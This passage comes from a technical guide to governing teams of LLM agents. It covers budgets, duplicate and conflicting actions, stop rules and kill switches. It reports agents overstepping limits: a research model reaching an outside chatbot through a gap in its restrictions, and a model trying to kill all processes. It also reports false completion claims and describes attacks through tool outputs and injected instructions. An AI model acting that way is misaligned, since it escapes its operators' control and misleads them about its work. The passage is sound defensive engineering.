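In a second experiment, agents acting as a researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked on 50 topics, with a total budget of 100,000 tokens per topic. Ye and Tan report zero budget violations, meaning that the agents' allowances never added up to more than the total. The agent that used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 was in this experiment, but its overspending didn't count as a violation because its allowance was still 40,000.

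Fifty runs are also too few to rule out rare failures. If a failure occurs in 5.8% of runs, there is a 5% chance of seeing none in 50. A program can check the sum of the allowances every time, so the small sample matters more for overspending by agents, where one known case in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

The experiment also compared the quality of the reports. The variance in quality was 26.7 times lower with the limits, but this was mostly because one run without limits failed. Excluding that run, the variance was 1.4 times lower.

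### What Bounded Autonomy tested

Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison between two versions of their agent. Both had the same division into subtasks, tools and maximum number of steps, but only one had the calibrated budgets, the Gateway's checks, verified completion and limited recovery after interruptions. The test used 127 tasks, most of them in customer service for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks.

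Without an attack, the controls had little effect on the overall results. Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks both with and without the controls, and used 0.2% more tokens with them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the controls raised success from 83% to 86% and cut token use by 1.4%. The changes were larger for some types of task. On the telephone tasks, for example, Qwen used 9.1% more tokens with the controls and completed 84% of the tasks instead of 87%.

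Chen and colleagues then simulated three attacks through the tools. One added up to 512 kilobytes of repetitive text to a tool's output. Another injected up to four false timeout errors that told the agent to try again. The third added up to four messages of 128 kilobytes each to the conversation, along with instructions to keep them. These are the results for Qwen at the highest intensity:

| Attack | Tokens per task without controls | Tokens per task with controls | Reduction | Success without controls | Success with controls |
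|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool output | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | – | 3 points lower |
| Induced errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |
| Growing context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |

Normal use was 179,400 tokens per task. The oversized output added 733,400 tokens per task to the uncontrolled agent's use, and the controls prevented about 96% of this increase. The induced errors added only 38,900, so there was little to save, and the controls prevented 29% of the increase.

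The Gateway's use of quotes helps explain the difference. A huge tool output sharply raises the quote for the next call, so the Gateway can refuse the call before the model processes the text. A 256-byte error message barely changes the quote, and each retry costs about as much as a useful call. The attack also ended after four errors, so the test shows little about a loop that would otherwise continue for hours, where a fixed budget should save far more.

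Under the context attack, the agent completed 43% of tasks with the controls and 57% without them, a difference of about 18 tasks out of 127. Chen and colleagues had set the budgets from runs without attacks, and the injected text used up tokens that the agent needed for its work. A governor can cap how much an attacker makes a company spend, but an attacker can also use the cap to make a task fail.

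The results with DeepSeek were similar. The controls reduced token use by about 74% under the largest tool output. They also lowered success at the highest intensity of the other two attacks.

All these tests used one tool-using agent, so they don't show how well the budgets would work for a team. The calibration also assumes that calls run one after another. Three consecutive calls that are each quoted at 40,000 tokens but use 25,000 need a starting budget of 90,000 tokens, while three agents making the same calls at once need 120,000. An operator who gives several agents a shared account therefore has to calibrate it on records of parallel runs, including the reservations that were open at the same time.

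## Preventing duplicate and conflicting actions

A team of agents can stay within its budget and still open the same ticket twice or overwrite finished work. To prevent this, the governor has to check each proposed action against both the ledger and what the other agents have done or are doing.

### Recognising a repeated call

The simplest test for duplicate calls compares the tool's name and arguments. The governor first puts both into a standard form, for example by sorting the arguments and filling in default values, so that equivalent requests produce the same text. It uses that text as the key to a table of stored results. When the second researcher asks for page 3 of the tax rule, the governor finds the key and returns the page that the first researcher fetched. The key should also include the agent's access rights, so that an agent can't get a stored document it isn't allowed to open.

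The table doesn't help if both researchers ask within the same second, because the first result hasn't arrived yet. So the governor enters the key when it sends a call and makes any later request for the same thing wait for that result. In the failed rounds described earlier, both researchers ran the same search against a dead service, and each search turned into 27 requests. Sharing one search would cut the requests per round from 57 to 30, so the team would pass 200 requests in the sixth round instead of the third. The tokens would still run out in the fourth round, because each agent still has to read the result.

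Stored results need an expiry time, which depends on how often the source changes. If changes come at random, every T minutes on average, the chance that a result is out of date after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/T). For a web page that changes once a month, the chance is about 0.14% after an hour. For a list of open tickets that changes every ten minutes, it is 39% after five minutes. Files in the team's own store don't need this estimate if every write passes through the gateway, because the governor can delete the stored copy whenever an agent changes the file.

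A program can match searches that differ only in wording by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar content. But "tax rate 2025" and "tax rate 2026" also have close embeddings, and confusing them would put the wrong rate into the software. A language model is better at telling them apart, but it would use more tokens than most search results contain, assuming 10,000 tokens per review as before. So matching by meaning is worthwhile mainly for tools that are slow or charge high fees. Even then, the governor should show the agent the earlier query and its result and let the agent decide whether to search again.

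### Repeats that should go through

Some identical calls are useful because the answer may have changed. If the coder asks every 30 seconds whether a long test has finished, and the governor keeps returning a stored "still running" for ten minutes, the coder may wait long after the test has ended. The governor should limit how often the coder can ask, but give a fresh answer to each permitted call. An agent should also get fresh data just before it changes something. Before closing a ticket, for example, the orchestrator has to know the ticket's current state, and even a one-minute-old copy may be wrong.

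A reviewer doing an independent check has to read the tax rule itself rather than the researcher's summary. The governor can safely supply the stored page unless the check is meant to catch an unreliable source, in which case the reviewer needs a different source.

The governor can't infer a call's purpose from its arguments. Whoever adds a tool should therefore state whether agents may share its results and for how long. Agents should also be able to request a fresh result, and that call should count toward their own allowance.

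Agents can also duplicate a whole task without making identical calls. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents wrote a compiler. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system Git made the later one choose another. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, which was one huge task, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with an established compiler and only a random selection of files with the new one, so that different agents met different bugs.

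Cursor, which makes coding tools, had a similar problem with design decisions. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that planning agents built the same component in different ways because they didn't know about each other. One run to build a database ended up with 54 software packages, including three for SQL, the database query language. A later system, which told planners never to delegate the same decision twice, ended up with nine. The orchestrator has to keep a record of which agent is deciding what to prevent this kind of duplication.

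### Making a repeated request take effect once

Some duplicate actions, such as a repeated search, only waste a call, but a duplicate payment costs the company money. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways in which the outside effects of an agent's work can go wrong. The first is duplication, as when a program pays an invoice, receives no confirmation and pays again.

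The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. The receiving service carries out the action and stores the key and the result in a single step. If a request with the same key arrives later, the service returns the stored result without repeating the action.

The key works only if it identifies the intended action. Suppose the coder and the reviewer both notice that the customer manual needs the new tax rate, and each asks to open a ticket. Random keys would produce two tickets, and so would keys based on the text of the request, because the coder writes "Update manual for new rate" and the reviewer writes "Manual shows old tax rate". The governor should build the key from the run, the subject and the type of action, such as "run 17, customer manual, open ticket". The first request then opens the ticket, and the second returns that ticket's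 number.

The governor can build that key only if both requests identify the manual as their subject, so the ticket tool should require agents to select a subject from a fixed list. The subjects also have to be narrow enough to distinguish unrelated errors in the manual. Otherwise, a ticket for a second error would get the same key, and the governor would suppress a ticket that the company needs.

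If the ticket system doesn't support keys, the governor can store them itself. This catches the second request as long as the outcome of the first is known. After a timeout, however, the ticket may or may not exist. The governor could include the key in the text of each ticket it requests, then search for that key before trying again.

Few tools are described well enough for a governor to choose the right response automatically. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Many carried the standard's labels, but these give only rough hints about a call and can't fully express any of the capabilities needed to rule out the eight failures. An operator therefore has to test how each important tool handles repeated requests.

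Keys also cover only one service at a time. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) notes that even if each service ignores repeated deliveries, a combination of different effects isn't guaranteed to happen exactly once. If opening a ticket should also send an email, a crash between the two can leave the ticket without the email, even though both services handle keys correctly.

### One file, two editors

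Different actions can also conflict, as when a researcher's save deleted the coder's changes to the tax table. Suppose the coder reads version 7 of tax.py at minute 0 and spends four minutes on a new rate calculation. At minute 1, the reviewer reads the same version to fix a rounding error elsewhere in the file, and it saves the fix at minute 3 as version 8. At minute 4, the coder saves its copy, still based on version 7, and erases the rounding fix.

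Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many apparent failures of communication between agents are conflicts of this kind. They point out that a tool call often takes milliseconds, while the model's reasoning between reading and writing takes seconds or minutes. As a rough calculation, if other agents change a file every 20 minutes on average, the chance of a change is 18% during four minutes of work and about 0.0003% during a four-millisecond database operation.

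#### Locks

With a lock, the coder reserves tax.py before reading it and releases it after saving. The reviewer must wait until minute 4 and finishes at minute 6 instead of minute 3. The lock must last from the read to the write. *Atomix* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating agents' tool calls, points out that locks on individual calls leave a gap between calls. Both agents could then read version 7 in turn, and the coder would still overwrite the reviewer's fix.

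Locks can also stop work altogether. If the coder holds tax.py and needs invoice.py, while the reviewer holds invoice.py and needs tax.py, each waits for the other forever, which is called a deadlock. A governor that records which agents are waiting for which can detect the deadlock, take the locks away from one agent and undo that agent's unfinished changes. Requiring agents to lock files in alphabetical order would prevent the deadlock, but agents often discover which files they need only as they work.

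In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post, Lin describes how Cursor first had its agents coordinate through a shared file, which they locked when claiming a task. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without locking it. A governor can prevent these mistakes by managing the locks itself and issuing each one as a lease, which expires unless the agent renews it. If the coder's lease on tax.py expires, the governor must also refuse the coder's late write, because another agent may be editing the file by then. Even with leases, agents still have to wait while another agent is using a file they need.

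#### Version checks

With a version check, both agents can work at the same time, and the governor compares versions when they save. The governor has recorded that the coder received version 7. When the coder tries to save at minute 4, the current version is 8, so the governor rejects the write, which would have overwritten the rounding fix. The comparison and the write must happen in a single step, like the check and reservation in the ledger. The general method is optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described in 1981. In its full form, a program keeps its changes private until the end, when the system checks whether anything the program read has changed. If so, the program starts again.

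When the governor refuses a change, the coder has to redo work. If redoing it takes three model calls of about 25,000 input tokens each, an 18% chance of conflict adds an average of 13,600 tokens for the first retry. Retries also fail in a busy file. If the file changes about every two minutes, a four-minute edit succeeds only 14% of the time and needs seven attempts on average. The governor can reduce the waste by explaining the refusal. Yang and colleagues contrast a bare "try again" with a message that names the other agent and the function it changed. If the coder knows only the rounding function is different, it can insert its calculation into version 8 without starting over.

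Version checks also block many harmless writes. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using a database with 16 types of operation, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. Just before each write, another program changed something. In 1,600 cases where the change was harmless, the version check blocked 80% of the writes. They also tested a check of the conditions that made the operation safe, for example that a data set had passed validation and nobody had published it yet. This check blocked none of the harmless writes. Neither check let through an unsafe write that the declared conditions covered. Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of changes, so the 80% doesn't show how often version checks raise false alarms in practice.

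The condition check covers only the conditions somebody has written down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside those conditions, and the check missed all five. In the example team, a condition such as "the old rate is still in the file" would let the coder's write through, and that write would delete the reviewer's fix unless the governor writes only the changed lines. The version check is safer for writing whole files.

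The governor should also record the version number when the model reads the data, rather than take it from the model's request. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote in its request, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions, because models sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the new version. When they used the number the system had recorded at the read, none got through. The models were small, with roughly four to eight billion parameters. A larger model might copy the number more reliably, but the governor already has the right number, so there is no reason to rely on the model for it.

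#### Separate copies

Agents can also work on their own copies and merge them later. Git compares both copies with the version they started from. If the coder and the reviewer changed different parts of tax.py, Git keeps both changes. If they changed the same lines, it reports a conflict. Yang and colleagues cite tests of a system called CAID in which a single agent scored 57.2%. Multiple agents scored 63.3% with separate copies, but only 55.5% in a shared workspace.

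Two changes can merge without a text conflict and still break the program. Suppose the coder changes a function so that it returns the tax rate as 19 instead of 0.19, and updates every place that uses it. Meanwhile, in another file, the reviewer adds an invoice line that still multiplies the price by the function's result. Git merges both changes without a warning, and the tax on a €100 item becomes €1,900. Each copy passed its own tests, so only a test of the merged program that includes the new invoice line would find the error.

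Carlini's agents each had their own copy of the code. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents usually resolved them. The harder problem came near the end, when new features kept breaking existing ones, and Carlini added automatic tests that changes had to pass. The project produced a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. Carlini doesn't report how much of that cost came from conflicts.

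Testing every change strictly can also hold up the team. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that when Cursor required the whole program to be correct before each save, one small error stopped everybody, and many agents tried to fix it at once. An integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the work, became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Cursor removed the requirement and the integrator, and accepted a small, steady number of errors, with a final round of repairs before release. For the tax software, this would be acceptable only if nothing reached customers before that final round.

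In January, Lin wrote that workers could resolve conflicts themselves, but in the later post about the database project, Lin says they are bad at it and tend to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. By then, Cursor's system could save up to 1,000 changes per second instead of 1,000 per hour, so conflicts were much more common. Cursor now gives each conflict to an agent that wrote neither change. Unlike the integrator, this agent handles only changes that conflict.

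Lin also compared the old and new systems on the same task with the same model. The old one had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it at about two hours, and the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Much of the difference arose because the old system saved changes about 70 times as fast. Conflicts per saved change fell from roughly one to about half a conflict or less, if the new system's pace stayed constant. Cursor had also added the neutral agent and shared design documents and begun to split up oversized files, one of which had collected 7,771 conflicts in the old run. Because Cursor introduced these measures together, the comparison doesn't show which helped most.

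### Telling the agent what changed

Locks and version checks both treat every overlap as a problem. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that lets agents judge which overlaps matter. The system ranks the agents when the run starts. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has already read, the system adds a note about the change to the lower-ranked agent's next input. That agent then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. If writes arrive in the wrong order, the system undoes them and reapplies them in rank order.

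Notes go in one direction only, because two agents that notify each other may never finish. If one agent must set x to half of y and the other must set y to half of x, each agent's correction would force the other to make a new one.

Lyu and colleagues ran ten pairs of tasks that they had designed to conflict, ten times with each method. In one pair, an agent repaired services that were running a faulty version of a program, while another set up a test copy of one of those services. The second agent read the faulty version before the repair, and the first listed the services before the copy existed. The copy therefore kept the fault, though both agents reported success. The results were:

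| Method | Average speed | Main problem | Time for the test-copy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1× | No parallel work | 50.2 s |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | 87% of runs failed | 31.8 s, wrong result |
| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per run | 53.1 s |
| Version checks | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per run | 63.7 s |
| Notes and repair | 1.4× | 5% of runs failed | 32.8 s |

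Version checks also used 83% more tokens than running the agents one after the other, while notes and repair used 15% more. Locks did badly because agents tend to read widely at the start, so each agent held read locks on things the other needed to change.

These figures describe pairs of agents that were certain to compete, so they don't show how often conflicts occur in normal work, and better evidence is scarce. Yang and colleagues cite the 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, in which misalignment between agents accounts for 36.9% of failures, but that category includes more than conflicts over shared data. Lyu and colleagues also tested their method against their own versions of the other methods, with one inexpensive model. In the 5% of runs that failed, an agent received the note and wrongly decided that it didn't matter. A governor can't prevent that, so notes are better for saving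 work than for protecting actions that must not go wrong.

For the example team, separate copies suit the program files, with tests on the merged version before release. Agents can't copy the ticket system because it is a single live service, so it needs a version check at each write. Locks are useful when the work between read and write takes milliseconds, such as adding a number to a shared counter. Agents can also use notes with all three methods. If the coder learns from a note at minute 3 that the reviewer has changed tax.py, it can adjust its work before the version check rejects its write.

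### Conflicts of meaning

The faulty test copy arose because one agent changed something the other had already read. Assigning separate files to each agent wouldn't have prevented this, because the two never wrote to the same object. Agents can also conflict without reading the same data. Suppose a customer service agent emails a customer to promise an €80 refund to their account within five days. Ten minutes later, another agent closes the account because the customer had asked to leave. Both calls succeed, one to the email system and the other to the account database, but the company now owes a refund and has no account to pay it into.

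To catch this, a governor needs four pieces of information:

- The email created an obligation to pay €80, which remains open until the payment has gone through.
- The email address and the account number belong to the same customer.
- A rule forbids closing an account with an open obligation.
- No other agent can create an obligation between the governor's check and the closing of the account.

Code can't reliably find a promise in the free text of an email. The company should therefore have a separate tool for promising refunds, which takes the customer and the amount as arguments, records the obligation and then sends the email. The governors in AMELI, the system for electronic auctions, already tracked obligations this way, because every message had a fixed form. A model could search ordinary emails for promises as an extra safeguard, but it would miss some.

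*When AI Agents Commit* extends the check before an action to cover data, evidence, policy and authority. For the refund, the check must confirm that the account still exists, the complaint behind the refund still stands, the amount is still within the company's limit, and the person who approved it hasn't withdrawn the approval. Any of these can change while an agent is working, but a version check on the account record would detect only a change to the account.

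A governor also can't check what it doesn't observe. Lyu and colleagues cite measurements from S-Bus, a system that uses agents' network traffic to reconstruct what they have read. On a set of coding tasks, 74% of reads didn't appear in that traffic. If an agent learned about a file from a local search or another agent's message, for example, the gateway would have no record that a later change to the file affects that agent.

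Design decisions cause similar conflicts in code. Lin describes planners that repeatedly reversed each other's changes because they disagreed about how the program should work, which merging the files couldn't resolve. Cursor has its agents write decisions into shared documents, and code that depends on a decision must include a reference to it, which the compiler checks. When two documents contradict each other, an agent reconciles them and uses the references to find the code that has to change. The example team could use the same method to settle whether a rate is written as 19 or 0.19.

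### Undoing actions that agents can't lock

A governor can't lock a customer's inbox or another company's booking system for an hour. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for long jobs that involve such systems. A saga is a series of steps, each paired with a compensating step that reverses its effect. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the third, second and first, in that order.

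Suppose the orchestrator opens a release ticket, saves the new tax table to the shared store and marks a related ticket as done. The reviewer then finds that the rate is wrong. The governor reopens the related ticket, restores the old tax table and cancels the release ticket. This doesn't undo everything, because the cancelled ticket stays in the records and colleagues may have read it. Restoring the old table would also delete any footnote a researcher had added in the meantime, so a compensating step needs the same version check as any other write.

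Running a step can destroy the information needed to undo it. In CoAgent, each tool that changes something has three parts. One saves what a reversal would need, another makes the change, and the third can reverse it. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves a copy of its contents. In a test on 71 tasks in which agents diagnosed and repaired faults in a computer cluster, the system built 12 tools that make changes, and the changes made by all 12 could be reversed. This result may not hold for other kinds of work, because most changes to a cluster's settings are easy to reverse.

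Trofimov and Novikov describe several ways compensation can fail. In one example, an agent with €1,500 for a trip books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. In another, a program gets no confirmation of a payment and issues a refund to be safe. If the payment never went through, the company has given money away. The governor should check whether the original action happened before compensating for it, or use a service that does this check itself. Even a successful compensation may come too late. If a supplier has started production because of an offer, withdrawing the offer doesn't undo the supplier's costs.

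The remedy for irreversible actions is to delay them. *Cordon* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. It holds outside effects such as emails until it has checked the whole task, then releases them together. CoAgent holds payments and emails until all higher-ranked agents have finished. In both systems, agents can do other work in the meantime, but not work that depends on the reply to a held email. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that negotiates for a customer and has to send an offer to learn how the other side responds. No check can then replace the decision to risk sending it. The governor can limit the size of the offer or ask a person to approve it first.

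## Deciding when to stop and stopping cleanly

Refusing one action leaves the agents running, and they may propose the same action again in the next round. To end the work, the governor needs stop conditions. Each has to cover the loop that actually repeats, as Hou and colleagues' code search showed, and each can misfire:

| Stop condition | What the governor measures | How the rule misfires |
|---|---|---|
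| Verified success | Files, tests and tickets, compared with a fixed list | The list omits something, so unfinished work passes |
| Exhausted budget | Budget left, compared with the next call's quote | The run ends one call before success |
| Deadline | Time since the run began | A slow provider uses up the time |
| No progress | Tokens used since the last verified improvement | Slow but useful work stops |
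| Repeated identical errors | Recent calls and the errors they returned | A brief fault looks permanent |
| Forbidden action | The proposed action, compared with the rules | A harmless mistake ends an agent's work, or another tool achieves the same effect unnoticed |
| Outside order | A stop command from an authorised person or monitor | The order names the wrong run, or nobody knows who may give it |

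In the design by Chen and colleagues, code handles patterns that take several calls to recognise. The Gateway checks a moving window of recent calls for loops without progress, repeated errors and identical calls. It acts when a count reaches a threshold the operator set before the run. It compares calls in a standard form because a new request number could otherwise make every repeat look different.

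Counting errors works only if the attempts are far enough apart. If the search service is down for two minutes, three failures within ten seconds give no more information than one. But if the error is that a file doesn't exist, waiting won't help.

The thresholds should also depend on what an agent can do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes tying each level of autonomy to its own execution budget, rollback duties and audit requirements. A research agent that only reads pages can therefore have looser limits than an orchestrator that closes tickets.

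### Checking that the work is finished

The orchestrator's report that a task is complete is model output and may be wrong. The orchestrator may have misread a test result, repeated a worker's mistaken claim or made up an answer, as some agents did in the tests with broken tools. The governor should therefore check the work whenever the orchestrator claims success.

Chen and colleagues have the Host make this check for every subtask. It reads the application's own records, such as an order's status, and tests them against a condition that the agent can't see. It also confirms that the subtask had no unauthorised side effects. Dependent subtasks can start only after both checks pass and the Host issues a certificate. This all runs in code, without a model call, and the word "completed" in an answer or a tool's output has no effect.

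The example team could have a checklist of 30 items: 20 tests on the merged program, six files that the reviewer must approve and four tickets that must have the right status. One test might calculate the tax on a €100 invoice, and another might check an invoice from before the new rate took effect. The agents must not be able to edit these tests. The governor should read the ticket statuses from the ticket system. It should also repeat every check at the end, because a later change can break something that passed earlier.

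The checklist can pass unfinished work or fail correct work. If no test covers refunds, the run may end while refunds still use the old rate. If a test looks for the rate in tax.py, it will fail correct work when the coder has moved the rate to another file for a good reason. A person or another model also has to judge whether the customer manual explains the change clearly, because code can't.

### Measuring progress

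The same checklist can show whether the team is making progress. The governor counts the items that pass, records the highest count so far, and treats only a new high as progress. If every increase counted, a coder could appear to make progress indefinitely by breaking and repairing the same test.

Research doesn't change the checklist at first, so the governor also counts each source page the team fetches for the first time as progress, up to 20 pages. The tax rule and the documentation fill 15, so the cap leaves some room for other sources but keeps endless browsing from counting.

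The governor then adds up the tokens used since the last progress. Tokens are a better measure than minutes because an agent uses none while it waits for a long test. The deadline covers a test that never ends. The governor keeps a separate total for each subtask so that progress on one, such as a new page, doesn't hide a loop in another.

```
after each settled call:
    idle = idle + tokens used
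    if the highest checklist count has risen,
       or one of the first 20 new pages has arrived:
        idle = 0
        warned = no

before each new call, or when an agent claims to be finished:
    if there is a stop order, or time is up:    stop what the rule covers
    if every checklist item passes:             end the run as finished
    if the action is forbidden:                 refuse it; if serious, stop the agent
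    if this call has failed 3 times with the
       same lasting error:                      refuse it
    if idle >= 240,000 and warned:              pause the subtask for review
    if idle >= 100,000 and not warned:          warn the agents; warned = yes
    if the budget can never cover the call:     stop the run
    otherwise:                                  reserve the budget and send the call
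```

In the loop over the missing source, the first failed round uses 115,000 tokens, so the warning goes out before the round ends. The second round brings the total to 244,000, and the governor pauses the loop before the third. The researchers keep returning the same page, but it doesn't reset the total because the team already has it.

The two thresholds should come from records of past runs. The operator can find the longest stretch without progress in each successful run, then take a high quantile of these values, as with budgets.

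The governor shouldn't treat a return to an earlier subtask as a failure in itself. Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested agents that could go back to any subtask. In simulated household tasks, where agents had to search for objects and recover from wrong guesses, this improved success. In crafting tasks with a fixed chain of steps, it often just added overhead. They mainly used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so the size of the effect may differ for current agents. Whatever its size, the governor can measure what each return achieves instead of counting returns.

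### Stopping late and stopping wrongly

An early stop saves tokens in a stuck run but also ends some runs that would have succeeded. Suppose that in a healthy run, the reviewer accepts the revised change with a probability of one half in each round, while in a stuck run it never does. The governor could stop the loop after one, two or three failed rounds:

| Stop after | Healthy runs stopped | Tokens used by the loop in a stuck run |
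|---|---|---|
| 1 failed round | 50% | 115,000 |
| 2 failed rounds | 25% | 244,000 |
| 3 failed rounds | 12.5% | 387,000 |

Whether to allow the third round depends on how many runs are stuck. The round uses 143,000 tokens, and a quarter of healthy runs need it. Half of those succeed, which avoids restarting them at about 484,000 tokens each. The average saving per healthy run is 0.125 × 484,000 − 0.25 × 143,000, or about 25,000 tokens. Each stuck run wastes the full 143,000. The third round saves tokens overall if fewer than about 15% of runs are stuck. If a failed task also delays a release or takes up an employee's time, the round is worthwhile even when a somewhat larger share of runs is stuck.

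Frequent checks make wrong stops more likely. Suppose a detector looks for loops at every tool call and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of checks. If the errors are independent, a healthy run with 200 checks has a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of being interrupted. For a normal run with 38 tool calls, the chance is still 17%.

#### Waiting for a second sign

The governor can require alarms at two consecutive checks before stopping a run. If false alarms are independent, this reduces the share of healthy runs it interrupts from 63% to about 0.5%. But false alarms tend to cluster, because whatever caused one is often still present at the next check. If half of all false alarms are followed by another at the next check, a single-alarm rule interrupts about 40% of healthy runs, and the two-alarm rule still interrupts 22%.

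A second sign is therefore more useful if it comes from a different source. Repeated searches alone may mean that a researcher is being thorough. If the checklist also hasn't improved and the searches return no new pages, a loop is much more likely. Waiting for the second sign delays the stop, and in the example loop the second round uses another 129,000 tokens.

#### Warning the agents first

A warning lets the agents change course, and a false one wastes little more than the tokens in the message. The governor must also cancel old warnings. If a second alarm ends the run no matter how long after the first it comes, independent false alarms still stop 26% of healthy runs over 200 checks, compared with about 2% if the second alarm must come within five checks of the first.

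Some violations are too serious for a warning. If an agent tries to read the governor's passwords, the governor should stop it at once.

#### Asking a person

A reviewer can recognise false alarms that code can't, but not if there are too many alarms to review. Suppose five in 100 runs are stuck and the detector catches them all. With a 63% false alarm rate among the other 95, it interrupts about 65 runs, only five of which are stuck. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes over five hours. Requiring two consecutive alarms before interrupting a run would reduce the interruptions to about six if errors are independent, or about 26 if they come in groups as above.

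The governor also needs a rule for when nobody answers an alert. OpenAI describes a monitor for long sessions that pauses the work and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, for internal work on its most capable models, OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes is half of the example team's hour, so its governor should pause the affected subtask during the review.

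A rule like this fails if people don't know whether the system has stopped. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, as it was expected to. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and it continued until somebody shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

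### The order of a clean stop

After the decision to stop, the governor should work through these steps in order:

1. Block new calls. The gateway refuses all model and tool calls from the run. It starts with the whole run because the agents would otherwise keep starting calls while the governor looks for the cause.
2. Decide the scope. The stop can cover one call, one agent, an agent with all its descendants, or the run. Agents outside the scope can continue.
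3. Revoke credentials. The stopped agents lose their passwords, session keys and leases, including any they passed on to sub-agents. The governor keeps its own access, which it needs for the remaining steps.
4. Settle calls in flight. The governor follows the ledger's usual rules and withholds the results from the agents.
5. Find background processes. This includes scripts, scheduled jobs and queued messages that can continue without a model.
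6. Record what was done. The record gives the reason for the stop and lists every outside action as completed, not carried out or unknown. This comes before any reversal because a reversal changes the evidence.
7. Undo what can be undone. The governor runs compensating steps for unwanted actions that it has confirmed. The pages that the researchers saved can stay.

A stop should have the smallest scope that covers its cause. If one search keeps failing, the governor only needs to block that search. If the coder has followed instructions from a malicious web page, its sub-agents have to stop too, because it may have passed the instructions on to them. If the cause is unclear, the whole run stays blocked.

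Agents shouldn't choose which processes to stop. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI model that found many stuck processes and issued a command to kill every process in its environment that it had permission to end. The command timed out before it ran. A governor that keeps a list of each agent's processes could have ended only the stuck ones.

#### Blocking calls outside the agents' code

OpenAI's *Control Room*, introduced in November 2026, blocks new model calls in this way across the company's research systems. Each research job includes its identifier in every request to a model, and the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a stop order marks the job as terminated, and Control Room denies its later requests. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the model because research code changes often and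 comes from many teams, while all requests to models pass through a few uniform routes.

Denial can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests. If each of the example team's five agents made a call every ten seconds, up to 20 more calls could start in that time. The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. In the September incident, most of the time passed between the alert and the shutdown, which a faster switch would not have shortened.

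Control Room stops model output, but the underlying process may keep running without access to a model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A script the agent started earlier could therefore still change files. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often false alerts led to a stop.

#### Finding what continues without a model

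A process often needs a moment to save its work before it stops. OpenShift's *Handling Job Timeouts and Interruptions* describes the usual two stages, in which the main process in a container receives a request to stop and then, after some time to react, a signal that it can't ignore. AWS's *StoppingCondition* sets this time at 120 seconds for jobs that train models. The coder's test program could use the delay to save its results so far. The governor should skip the delay if it stops an agent for a forbidden action, since the agent's scripts could use the time to continue.

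A stop signal sent to an agent's main process doesn't automatically reach every process it has started. If each agent runs in its own container, the governor can delete the container and everything inside it instead of searching for each process.

After stopping an agent, the company also has to check work that has already left the container. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has sent to another system, so the company has to find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped. The article also cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to cut network connections, including those between agents and the machines that run their models.

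#### Before anything restarts

In October 2026, three US government bodies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that organisations should preserve as much of the affected environments as an investigation needs and, before restarting agents, confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.

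After one of its own stops, OpenAI checked each workload individually. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes. The example team's governor can do the same by releasing the researchers first and the coder only after it has restored the correct tax table.

### A second chance from a fixed pool

Stopping a run because one subtask fails near the end can waste good work. But granting a fresh budget after every stop would let an agent, or an attacker who provokes interruptions, keep the run going indefinitely. Chen and colleagues therefore set aside 10% of the run's budget as a recovery pool that all interrupted subtasks share. A run may make at most three recovery attempts, one at a time, and failed attempts count toward this limit. Retrying or using a new agent name does not refill the pool.

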